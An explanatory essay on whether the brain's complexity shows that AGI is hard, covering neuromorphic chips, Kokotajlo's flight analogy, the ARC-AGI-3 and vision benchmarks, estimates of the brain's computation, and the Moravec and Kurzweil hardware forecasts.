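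Researchers often estimate the saving from the cost of arithmetic on an older type of chip, about 0.9 picojoules for an addition and 4.6 for a multiplication with an addition. If each unit fires in a fraction r of T time steps, the ratio of energy used is:

E(spiking) / E(ordinary) = r × T × 0.9 / 4.6

The spiking network uses about 16 per cent as much energy as the conventional one when it runs for four steps and its units fire a fifth of the time. It saves almost nothing when it runs for ten steps and its units fire half the time. The formula also leaves out the energy needed to move data between memory and processor, which is often more than the arithmetic uses.

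Spiking networks used to be much less accurate than ordinary ones, partly because a spike is all or nothing and backpropagation needs smooth slopes. Researchers now substitute an artificial slope during training. In 2024 a spiking transformer from the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached 86.2 per cent on ImageNet, about four points below the best convolutional network described above, which was trained on far more images. In 2025 another group at the academy released two SpikingBrain language models, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. The group adapted them from existing models and ran them on ordinary graphics chips, so most of the hoped-for energy saving still depended on hardware that didn't exist.

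Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is one of the largest neuromorphic machines. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel reports more than 15 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with a theoretical figure of nearly 3 trillion for Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the time. However, Intel measured its figure on a test network that was fed random noise, with 90% of its connections missing and only 10% of its units active. The advantage was smaller on a real task. In 2025, researchers ran a language model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2 and reported up to three times the speed of comparable transformers on a small graphics processor, using half the energy.

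IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million spiking neurons and used about 70 milliwatts, but few people found a use for it. The same team's NorthPole chip of 2023 dropped the spikes and runs ordinary neural networks. It keeps one idea from the brain, which is to store the weights beside the circuits that use them. On a standard convolutional network, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with a comparable process. In 2024 IBM ran a language model of 3 billion weights on sixteen NorthPole cards. Together they drew 672 watts and produced about 28,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, using roughly 0.024 joules per token. The model needed sixteen cards because each chip holds only a few hundred megabytes, and a model of a trillion weights would need thousands.

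## Does the brain's complexity show that AGI is hard?

A child learns to speak from far fewer words than a chatbot reads during training, and after an injury the brain can sometimes shift a lost ability to another region. People who expect AGI to take a long time often cite such facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), reduced their reasoning to a pattern:

- The brain has a property X that seems important to how it works.
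- Nobody knows how to build an AI with property X.
- Evolution took a long time to produce X.
- Therefore transformative AI is not near.

A friend who read Kokotajlo's draft suggested several properties that could be X, including a learning rule unlike backpropagation, the possible role of glial cells (which support neurons), and the growth of new neurons. Kokotajlo accepted that such properties might be important and hard to reproduce, but he called the argument "bogus" because this would be just as true if transformative AI were only a few years away.

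### What evolution would have produced anyway

Suppose that a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for AGI. Kokotajlo argues that our brains would still look exactly as they do, because natural selection would have ruled out the simple design. The brain uses about 20 watts, so one ten times as large would use about 200, roughly twice what the whole body uses at rest, and it would make birth even harder. A child who took ten times as long to grow up would also be far more likely to die first from a predator or an accident. But natural selection already acts on millions of individuals in every generation, so instincts and special-purpose circuits can evolve with few extra resources. Some of these may only keep an animal interested in food, safety and offspring, without making it more capable.

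Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

new odds that AGI is hard = old odds × P(complex brain | AGI is hard) / P(complex brain | AGI is easy)

If evolution would almost certainly produce a complex brain whether AGI is hard or easy, the brain's complexity barely changes the odds that AGI is hard. More examples of complexity don't help, because we would expect each of them either way.

The reply counters the argument from complexity, but evolution also offers evidence from how often a trait has arisen. Powered flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. A single origin is more likely if intelligence is hard to produce than if it is easy. How much more likely is unclear, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and its benefits may seldom make up for that, even where it could evolve.

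### Efficient birds and wasteful aeroplanes

Energy efficiency is a property that birds need and early aeroplanes largely lacked. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines. It multiplies each flyer's mass by the distance it travels and divides by the energy it uses. Five of the results are:

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
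|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 0.19 to 0.46 | 2 to 4.6 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

By the middle estimates, the albatross is about fifty times as efficient as the Wright Flyer and nearly four times as efficient as the 747. The last column mostly reflects size, since a butterfly weighs about half a gram.

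The first measure depends on two features of the flyer:

mass × distance / energy = η × (L/D) / g

Here η is the share of the energy that pushes the flyer forward, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and g is the strength of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A 747 has an η of about 0.35 and an L/D of about 17, which gives 0.61, the middle of its range in the table. A bird with a low η would starve, whereas an aeroplane would burn more fuel and have a shorter range but could still take off.

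AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (2020) uses an average ground speed of 12 metres per second, which at 240 metres per kilojoule means the albatross burns about 50 watts. The bird also gets energy from the wind, which the calculation leaves out. AI Impacts considers all these figures weak evidence about what is possible, because neither evolution nor the engineers were aiming at this measure alone.

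Efficiency is therefore a good example of a feature that was vital to the organism but unnecessary for the first machine. Someone who argued in 1895 that powered flight was far off because nobody could match an albatross's efficiency would have been right about the efficiency but wrong about the timing, since the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

### Engine power and bird muscle

Kokotajlo's other main premise is that a design problem gets easier as engineers get more of a *key variable*, the measurable quantity whose growth is said to determine when a technology becomes possible. For flight, he chose the engine's power-to-weight ratio. He says a stronger engine would have increased the number of designs that could fly, but would not have rescued Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine. He doesn't claim that enlarging a bad design will make it work.

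The formula given earlier, P/W = v × (D/L), supports him. An aircraft with more power for its weight can tolerate more drag, so it can fly with less efficient wings. But power doesn't replace every kind of knowledge. Kokotajlo imagines a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity, simple enough to design with little insight. It would tip over, because the rotors' thrust tilts with the craft and doesn't bring it upright. Modern quadcopters have enough power to stay up without wings, but they need electronics that adjust the motors many times a second to keep them level.

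Kokotajlo thinks the key variables for AI are the size of the network and the length of its training. The vision transformer is a good example of the trade he has in mind between training and design, since it could do without built-in local connections once it had enough pictures. The milestone he suggests is having enough computing power to train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Shorty, an invented optimist in his essay, expects the remaining details to take only a few years after that. Kokotajlo himself leaves open how much more researchers would have to discover.

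To test the idea on flight, Kokotajlo hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to find the power and weight of historical engines, mainly from before 1910. The engines improved steadily over time, and the first aeroplanes flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle.

Kokotajlo lists several limitations of the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, though Kokotajlo thinks sources would have mentioned any that were far ahead of their time. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, perhaps half of which was not engine, so the engines' power-to-weight ratios should be somewhat higher. He checked that this does not affect the two best steam engines. The figure for bird muscle comes from a single species, but he thinks that doubling or halving it would not change the overall result much.

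The Wright Flyer's engine does fall in the right range. Hobbs (1971), in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, puts the power used in the first flight at about 12 horsepower and the engine's weight at 140 to 180 pounds, depending partly on which accessories are included. That is 110 to 140 watts per kilogram. Bird flight muscle produces roughly 100 watts per kilogram in steady flight and up to about 400 in an explosive take-off. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle produces about a tenth as much as bird muscle, so these engines may have been the first power source clearly better than a person pedalling or flapping.

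### Langley's better engine

In 1903 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a much better engine than the Wrights, but his aircraft failed. He had flown unpiloted steam-powered models in 1896, one of which covered 3,300 feet, and in 1898 he got $50,000 from the War Department to build a machine that could carry a person, according to Monash University. His assistant Charles Manly rebuilt an unreliable rotary engine by Stephen Balzer into a water-cooled one with fixed cylinders. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* quotes a March 1903 letter in which Manly reported that the engine weighed 120 pounds and produced 52 horsepower.

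| | Wrights' engine | Manly's engine for Langley |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 12 hp | about 52 hp |
| Weight | 140 to 180 lb | about 120 lb |
| Weight per horsepower | 12 to 15 lb | about 2.3 lb |
| Power per kilogram | 110 to 140 W | about 700 W |
| Result in December 1903 | flew for 59 seconds | crashed at launch |

Manly's engine was five to six and a half times as powerful for its weight as the Wrights'. Google Arts & Culture gives a similar figure for Manly's engine, 2.4 pounds per horsepower, and says that this was the best ratio of any engine in the world until 1906 and that the engine could run for up to ten hours. Hobbs warns against comparing the two development efforts, because the Wrights wanted an adequate engine quickly and cheaply, while Manly spent much more time and money on an extraordinarily light one. But that doesn't affect the comparison of power and weight.

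The extra power should have made Langley's task much easier. The Flyer and its pilot weighed about 340 kilograms and flew at about 14 metres per second through the air. With 12 horsepower and propellers that turned 66 per cent of it into useful work, the Flyer needed nearly 8 newtons of lift for every newton of drag. With 52 horsepower, an aircraft of the same weight and speed would have needed fewer than 2, so Langley could have accepted much more drag from thicker struts and extra bracing.

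According to the National Air and Space Museum's *Langley Aerodrome A*, he had instead enlarged his successful models, whose aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-sized machine. Geometry explains part of the problem. Making every dimension four times as large raises the weight 64-fold but the wing area only 16-fold, so each square foot of wing has to carry four times the load. The stress in the frame also rises fourfold. The machine crashed on 7 October and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew. *Note 28*, from a history of racing engines, attributes the crashes to structural weakness, not to the engine.

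The Wrights had decided early on that control was the basic problem and the engine could wait. Hobbs quotes a September 1901 lecture in which Wilbur said that a suitable engine was "entirely practicable" and that several builders had already made lighter ones. Those motors weighed 9 pounds per horsepower or less, so they were lighter for their power than the engine the brothers flew with two years later. The brothers began work on their own engine just before Christmas 1902 and had it running in about two months. Unlike Langley, they had practice on gliders, a set of wing measurements, and a way to balance in the air by twisting the wings.

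### Who invented flight, and when

Kokotajlo answers cases like Langley's by arguing that insight and experiment decided who invented flight, but the power-to-weight ratio of engines decided the decade in which it happened. Langley's failure fits this well. It shows that a good engine was not enough, but Kokotajlo never claimed it was, and rivals flew successfully in the same month.

But light engines set the date of powered flight in part because people had already spent a century on the other problems. Cayley had separated lift from thrust by 1799, and Lilienthal had made his glides by 1896. If engineers had somehow obtained a light engine in 1799, they might still have needed decades to work out wings and control. AI researchers have likewise been working on neural networks since 1943, but nobody knows how much of the work needed for AGI they have done.

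Kokotajlo may also have picked the key variable with hindsight. He says he guessed it before he had any data and looked up the Wrights' engine only halfway through his first draft, so he did not fit his choice to the graph. But he already knew that aeroplanes have engines and roughly when they first flew. A fair test would have to use only what people could have known beforehand.

Some of them did choose correctly. The subscriber who wrote to Scientific American in 1853 proposed this ratio, while Le Conte relied on the weight of the largest flying birds. A careful reader could have preferred the subscriber's variable, because the mechanics of flight connect power to staying in the air but set no limit of fifty pounds. No comparable theory connects a network's size and training time to general intelligence. Researchers know that larger networks trained for longer do better, but they can't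 tell from this how large is large enough. Kokotajlo acknowledges that his essay doesn't argue for his choice of variables in AI.

A made-up example shows how much hindsight can weaken the evidence from a single case. Suppose two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. Under the first, a technology has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within a decade of matching biology on the right variable. Under the second, it has only a 20 per cent chance of doing so, by coincidence. If the variable was named in advance, one success raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose a historian can choose from five variables, of which only one is the right one and each of the others has a 20 per cent chance of matching by coincidence. At least one will match in 92 per cent of cases under the first hypothesis and 67 per cent under the second, so finding a match raises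 the probability of the first only to about 58 per cent. Kokotajlo's case lies somewhere between these extremes. He calls flight weak evidence and asks for a study of other technologies with biological counterparts.

However, his criticism of the property-X argument requires only that organisms can have important properties that a useful machine doesn't need, so it doesn't depend on the engine data. To defend the property-X argument, a sceptic has to show that X is probably necessary for transformative AI and that researchers won't find a way to produce it soon after they have enough computing power.

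### Learning from little data

Kokotajlo thinks data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, is one of the better candidates for X. A weak version of the argument rests only on the claims that people learn from much less data than AI does and that this matters to people. He replies that aeroplanes work even though a bird as wasteful as one would soon die.

He then sketched a stronger version, inspired by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. An AI might learn call-centre work from millions of recorded calls, but nobody has millions of examples of running a company or leading an army. By the time a slow learner had gathered enough experience, the world would have changed or its mistakes would have done too much damage, so the AI would need to learn from much less data. According to the argument, researchers had failed to achieve this for decades, larger networks improve too slowly to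 close the gap, and searching for a better design the way evolution did would take too much computation. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but didn't accept it, partly because he suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about the energy efficiency or control of aircraft.

"Data efficiency" can refer to two abilities, and AI's record on them differs. One is acquiring general competence from scratch. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, so the models used more than 100,000 times as much language. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the child also learns from seeing, touching and acting. The gap is still very large, but models have become highly capable without closing it. Developers could supply more text instead, so much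 intellectual work has not required this kind of efficiency.

The stronger argument depends on the other ability, learning a *new* task quickly. Progress on this came sooner than the sketch predicted. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from two hours of play per game. Its median score across 26 games was 109 per cent of the human benchmark. But it had to learn each game separately, and video games give constant, exact feedback that a company's managers rarely get.

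### ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released a more demanding test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on its previous competition, the foundation had expected the new score to allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

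For each level that an AI completes, the score is:

S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is the number taken by a fairly efficient person who had never seen the game. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Efficiency above 1.15 times the human level earns no extra credit. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

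At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent. The testers stop an AI once it has used five times as many actions as a person, so any level it completes earns at least about 4 per cent. To average below 1 per cent, the models must have failed almost every level after the easy opening ones, not just learned slowly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a purpose-built learning program had reached 12.58 per cent in a smaller preview.

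The foundation drew a conclusion much like the property-X argument. It wrote that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on knowledge of the subject, and that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, reports 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

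If a model were equally efficient on every level, a score of 70.3 per cent would mean it used about 19 per cent more actions than the human benchmark, and 79 per cent would mean about 12 per cent more. A model could also get about 67 per cent on a five-level game by matching people on the first four levels and failing the last. Either way, models went from failing almost everywhere to coming close to the human benchmark within eight months, so a sceptic who had chosen this ability as X would have been wrong to think it far off. These games don't test the foundation's separate remark about innovation.

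The human standard is lower than "humans can solve 100% of the environments" suggests. The foundation had ten people try each game and accepted the game if at least two finished it. The score counts only moves in the game, not a model's hidden reasoning or the trillions of words it was trained on. It therefore measures how quickly a trained system learns something new. This suits the argument about running a company, but not a comparison with a newborn child.

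Models may also have improved by practising on similar games. The foundation suspected this had happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour numbering without being told it. To make such practice less useful, it kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones. It reports scores only on the private games, so they aren't comparable with results such as those in *Schema* (2026), which uses all 25 public games. The foundation is also right to be concerned about special setups. A specially designed set of tools and instructions raised an earlier Claude model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but made no difference on another. The standard scores are therefore better evidence of general learning, though even they come from short games in which a player can safely experiment.

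### Humanity's First Exam: seeing reliably

Reliable vision is another candidate for X. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that are easy for people, based on ones that some model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When Kelly's team required consistently correct answers over repeated tries and slightly changed questions, these models averaged 86 per cent. Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of wrong answers.

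That figure is a share of the errors, not an error rate. If it also holds for the five best models, misperception causes between 1.5 and 3 wrong answers in every hundred on a single try. The questions also came from known failures, so models probably do better on ordinary pictures. But an assistant that reads charts or operates software has to get hundreds of small details right. If it got each step right 98 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete about 13 per cent of hundred-step tasks without a mistake.

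Reliable perception is probably necessary for AGI, since much intellectual work involves diagrams, screens and photographs. It is less clearly necessary for transformative AI, which might have its effect through software and mathematics. It is hard to say whether researchers will soon achieve reliable perception. The high single-try scores suggest that the gap is small, but extra reasoning helped far less with visual errors than with text errors, since a model that misreads a picture can reason for longer without correcting the misreading. More computation helped only when it went to the part that was failing, just as Langley's extra horsepower did not fix his aircraft's weak frame.

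The exam doesn't show that AI needs the brain's visual machinery. Kelly's team compared finished models rather than designs with and without features borrowed from biology, and better training pictures or sharper images might fix the errors. Perception also doesn't seem to limit models on every task. The foundation concluded from the 97.1 per cent result that models could see its coloured grids well enough.

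### When biological detail matters

Engineers can ignore a biological detail when they care only about the result and have another way to get it. Fuel made up for an aeroplane's inefficiency, and huge amounts of text made up for a model's slow learning in training. In each case engineers had plenty of a resource that the organism lacked.

The brain's detail is harder to ignore when no substitute for it is available. A robot that breaks an expensive part with every mistake can't practise millions of times, and a manager may see only a few comparable crises in a career. In such work an AI needs to learn from few examples, though not necessarily in the way a brain does. The claim that it must use the brain's mechanism needs further evidence, such as other designs repeatedly failing despite ample data and computing power.

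Biological detail also matters to forecasters who use the brain to estimate how much computation AGI might need. If glial cells or chemical processes inside neurons perform much of the brain's computation, an estimate based only on connections between neurons will be too low. An engineer can leave those processes out of a design, but a forecaster has to decide which of them to count.

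## How much computation the brain performs, and the dates drawn from it

Forecasters who compare computers with the brain have to estimate how much computation the brain performs, and their estimates range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ operations per second. Carlsmith (2020) compared these estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer with the right program would need to do any mental task a person can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week.

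How much computation the brain performs is a different question from how little would be enough to do the same tasks. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one bridge like it. If you count its bricks, you know how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Counting signals between neurons

The most common method starts from synapses. When a neuron fires, its spike travels to thousands of synapses, and at each one it pushes the voltage of the next neuron up or down. The cost of modelling this is:

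FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in all. The firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several early estimates used a similar rate for the whole brain. But in 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that neurons averaging 1.8 spikes per second would need more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

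A single addition per spike may be enough, as in a spiking network. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case details matter, such as how each signal rises and fades. This gives:

Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The range assumes that a synapse requires no computation until a spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse once a millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

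A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, and the cost depends heavily on how much detail it includes:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Simplified spiking neuron (Izhikevich) | 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
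| Equations for currents through the cell's membrane (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network trained to imitate one cortical neuron | 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ |

The last row comes from a 2021 paper by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained networks to predict the output of a very detailed simulation of one neuron. One hidden layer was enough until they included a particular type of receptor, and then they needed seven layers. Carlsmith takes this result seriously but doesn't think it settles much, because a smaller network might be enough. He also points out that needing a powerful system to predict something doesn't make the thing itself equally powerful. For example, meteorologists need supercomputers to predict hurricanes, but a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does.

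Learning requires additional computation because it changes the strengths of synapses, and nobody knows what rule it follows. Carlsmith guesses that 100 FLOP per spike would cover it, partly because backpropagation only about doubles the computation needed to run a network. He doubts that computation in glial cells would raise the total much. They are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

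### Scaling up from the eye

A second method avoids the details of neurons. It starts with how much computation a program needs to do the work of one part of the brain, then scales that amount up to the size of the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, so he knew how much computation they needed to find edges and movement in video.

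The retina does similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot's program takes about 100 instructions to do this for one patch, so matching the retina takes:

10⁶ patches × 10 times per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small beside the other uncertainties. This estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec acknowledges is probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating how much computation efficient programs would need to do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons.

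The estimate depends heavily on the multiplier used to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec used volume. Carlsmith calculates that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would give 10¹² to 10¹³ calculations per second, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, which would give 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Anders Sandberg, who has written on brain emulation, preferred to count neurons because the two tissues are built differently. Moravec replied that neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed.

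Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue's speed would have taken them about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and a different fraction would have supported a different estimate just as well.

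Better software also soon made Deep Blue's speed unnecessary. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

Carlsmith also tries the method on the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He supposes that a human-level classifier would need 100 times as much, and that this work uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. That puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He admits that it may not make sense to assign this work a fraction of the brain's capacity.

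Language models now offer another way to estimate the brain's computation. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights and needs about two operations per weight for each token, or 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, it needs 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If writing at that level used a tenth of the brain's capacity, the whole brain's capacity would be about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This estimate is no more reliable than those from vision, because the fraction is a guess and the model is better than most people at some kinds of writing and worse at others.

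### Limits from energy and communication

Physics can supply a ceiling. By *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero, about 310 degrees for a living brain. The minimum is therefore about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

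If each FLOP erased a single bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Real FLOPs erase more than one bit, so Carlsmith puts the limit lower, at about 10²¹ FLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the circuits that today's chips use to multiply.

This method estimates the most computation a conventional computer could do with the brain's energy, and the brain may do far less. The limit could also be too low for the brain, because a computer can in principle carry out long calculations while erasing very few bits. If the brain worked like that, matching it on ordinary hardware could take more operations than the limit allows. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked about this thought it unlikely.

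The organisation AI Impacts tried a fourth method, based on communication. It estimated that signals pass along connections in the brain 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times a second. Computers working through large networks of linked data followed about 1.7 × 10⁹ links per second for every 10¹² FLOP/s they could perform. If the brain had the same ratio of communication to arithmetic, it would perform roughly 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no strong reason to expect the same ratio, since engineers can add arithmetic units to a chip without adding connections. Carlsmith mentions the method mainly to encourage others to develop it.

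### What the brain achieves and how it does it

Estimates of the brain's computation based on the retina depend heavily on what the computer has to match. Moravec's program needs about 1,000 operations per second for each nerve fibre because it only has to find edges and movement. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes the retina sends. Carlsmith estimates that one network, trained on salamander cells, needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per fibre, and another, trained on primate cells, about 10⁸. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, compared with 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for Moravec's approach.

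Part of this gap arises because Moravec left out some of the retina's functions, such as adjusting to changes in brightness, anticipating where a moving object will be, and signaling when an expected flash fails to appear. But Carlsmith would be surprised if these functions multiplied the computation required by 10,000. The networks may also be larger than necessary, and reproducing every spike is a stricter requirement than extracting the same information from a scene.

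Carlsmith shows the same effect with a chip whose speed is known. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses and spikes could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way, or underestimate it if the count misses work done inside neurons.

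The inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimates differ for this reason too. In 2005 he derived estimates of 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ calculations per second from programs that did the work of particular brain regions, but he allowed 10¹⁹ for a simulation faithful enough to preserve one person's personality. Emulating the brain molecule by molecule would take far more. AGI needs to perform tasks such as reviewing a scientific paper, which doesn't require simulating a particular person's brain, so the lower figures are the relevant ones, provided that someone can write or train the program.

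Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. Carlsmith is a philosopher and describes these as personal judgements, and neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also suspects that his choice of experts to consult favoured people inclined towards low figures. The estimates from different methods overlap, but they aren't fully independent, because most published counts multiply roughly the same numbers of synapses and spikes.

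### The forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil

Forecasters turned such estimates into dates by extending the trend in computer speed to *hardware parity*, the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as they think the brain does.

Moravec first estimated the brain's computation and drew a date from it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critical essay written as imaginary conversations, Moravec's estimate in the book was 10¹³ operations per second, and he predicted strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. Carlsmith instead gives the 1988 estimate as 10¹⁴. He has probably confused the book with Moravec's 1998 article, because he credits the book with a sentence about the brain's size that appears word for word in the article.

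In that article, Moravec used the higher figure of 10¹⁴ and a different kind of machine. He argued that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to be fast enough before 2030.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil reached a much higher figure, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. With the firing rates Carlsmith prefers, the same calculation gives only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. Kurzweil expected a personal computer costing about $1,000 to match the brain by around 2020. In 2005 he rounded the figure to 10¹⁶, kept the 2020 date, and predicted human-level AI for 2029.

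| Forecast | Brain's speed | Machine | Predicted date | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Supercomputer | About 2010 | 2000 to 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Home computer | Before 2030 | 2020 to 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | About 2020 | Not yet |

### When the hardware arrived

Supercomputers reached Moravec's 1988 target early. IBM's ASCI White had a theoretical peak of 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2000, and Japan's Earth Simulator sustained 3.6 × 10¹³ on a standard test in 2002. Yudkowsky's date of 2008 for this milestone is therefore too late. A Foresight Institute blog post written while IBM was still planning its Roadrunner machine put a Blue Gene supercomputer above 10¹⁴, and Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ in 2008.

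Home computers reached the 1998 target in the 2020s, as Moravec had predicted. In 2020 Nvidia launched the RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card that could perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the low precision neural networks use, though only 3 × 10¹³ at the usual 32 bits. The RTX 5090, launched in 2025, passed 10¹⁴ at 32 bits. Its official price was $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars, but that didn't include the rest of the computer.

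By the same measure, a $1,000 computer in 2020 was more than a hundred times slower than Kurzweil had predicted. He had assumed that the speed available for a given price would double every year, or 23 times between 1997 and 2020. Starting from his figure of 2 × 10⁹ calculations per second for 1997, it doubled between 15 and 16 times. Even at its lowest precision, the 2025 card reaches only about 3 × 10¹⁵.

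Moravec's forecast left a wider margin for slower progress. He put the speed available to a typical AI program in 1998 at 500 million instructions per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ instructions per second takes between 17 and 18 doublings, so at the rate he reported, one doubling a year, machines would have reached that speed around 2016. His date of "before 2030" allowed for a doubling time of up to about 22 months.

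Moravec's memory requirement is further from being met. He estimated the brain's memory at 10¹⁴ bytes, one for each of its 100 trillion synapses. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, about 1/3,000 of that. Carlsmith warns that his FLOP/s figures assume enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep the processors busy.

### What AI could do at the time

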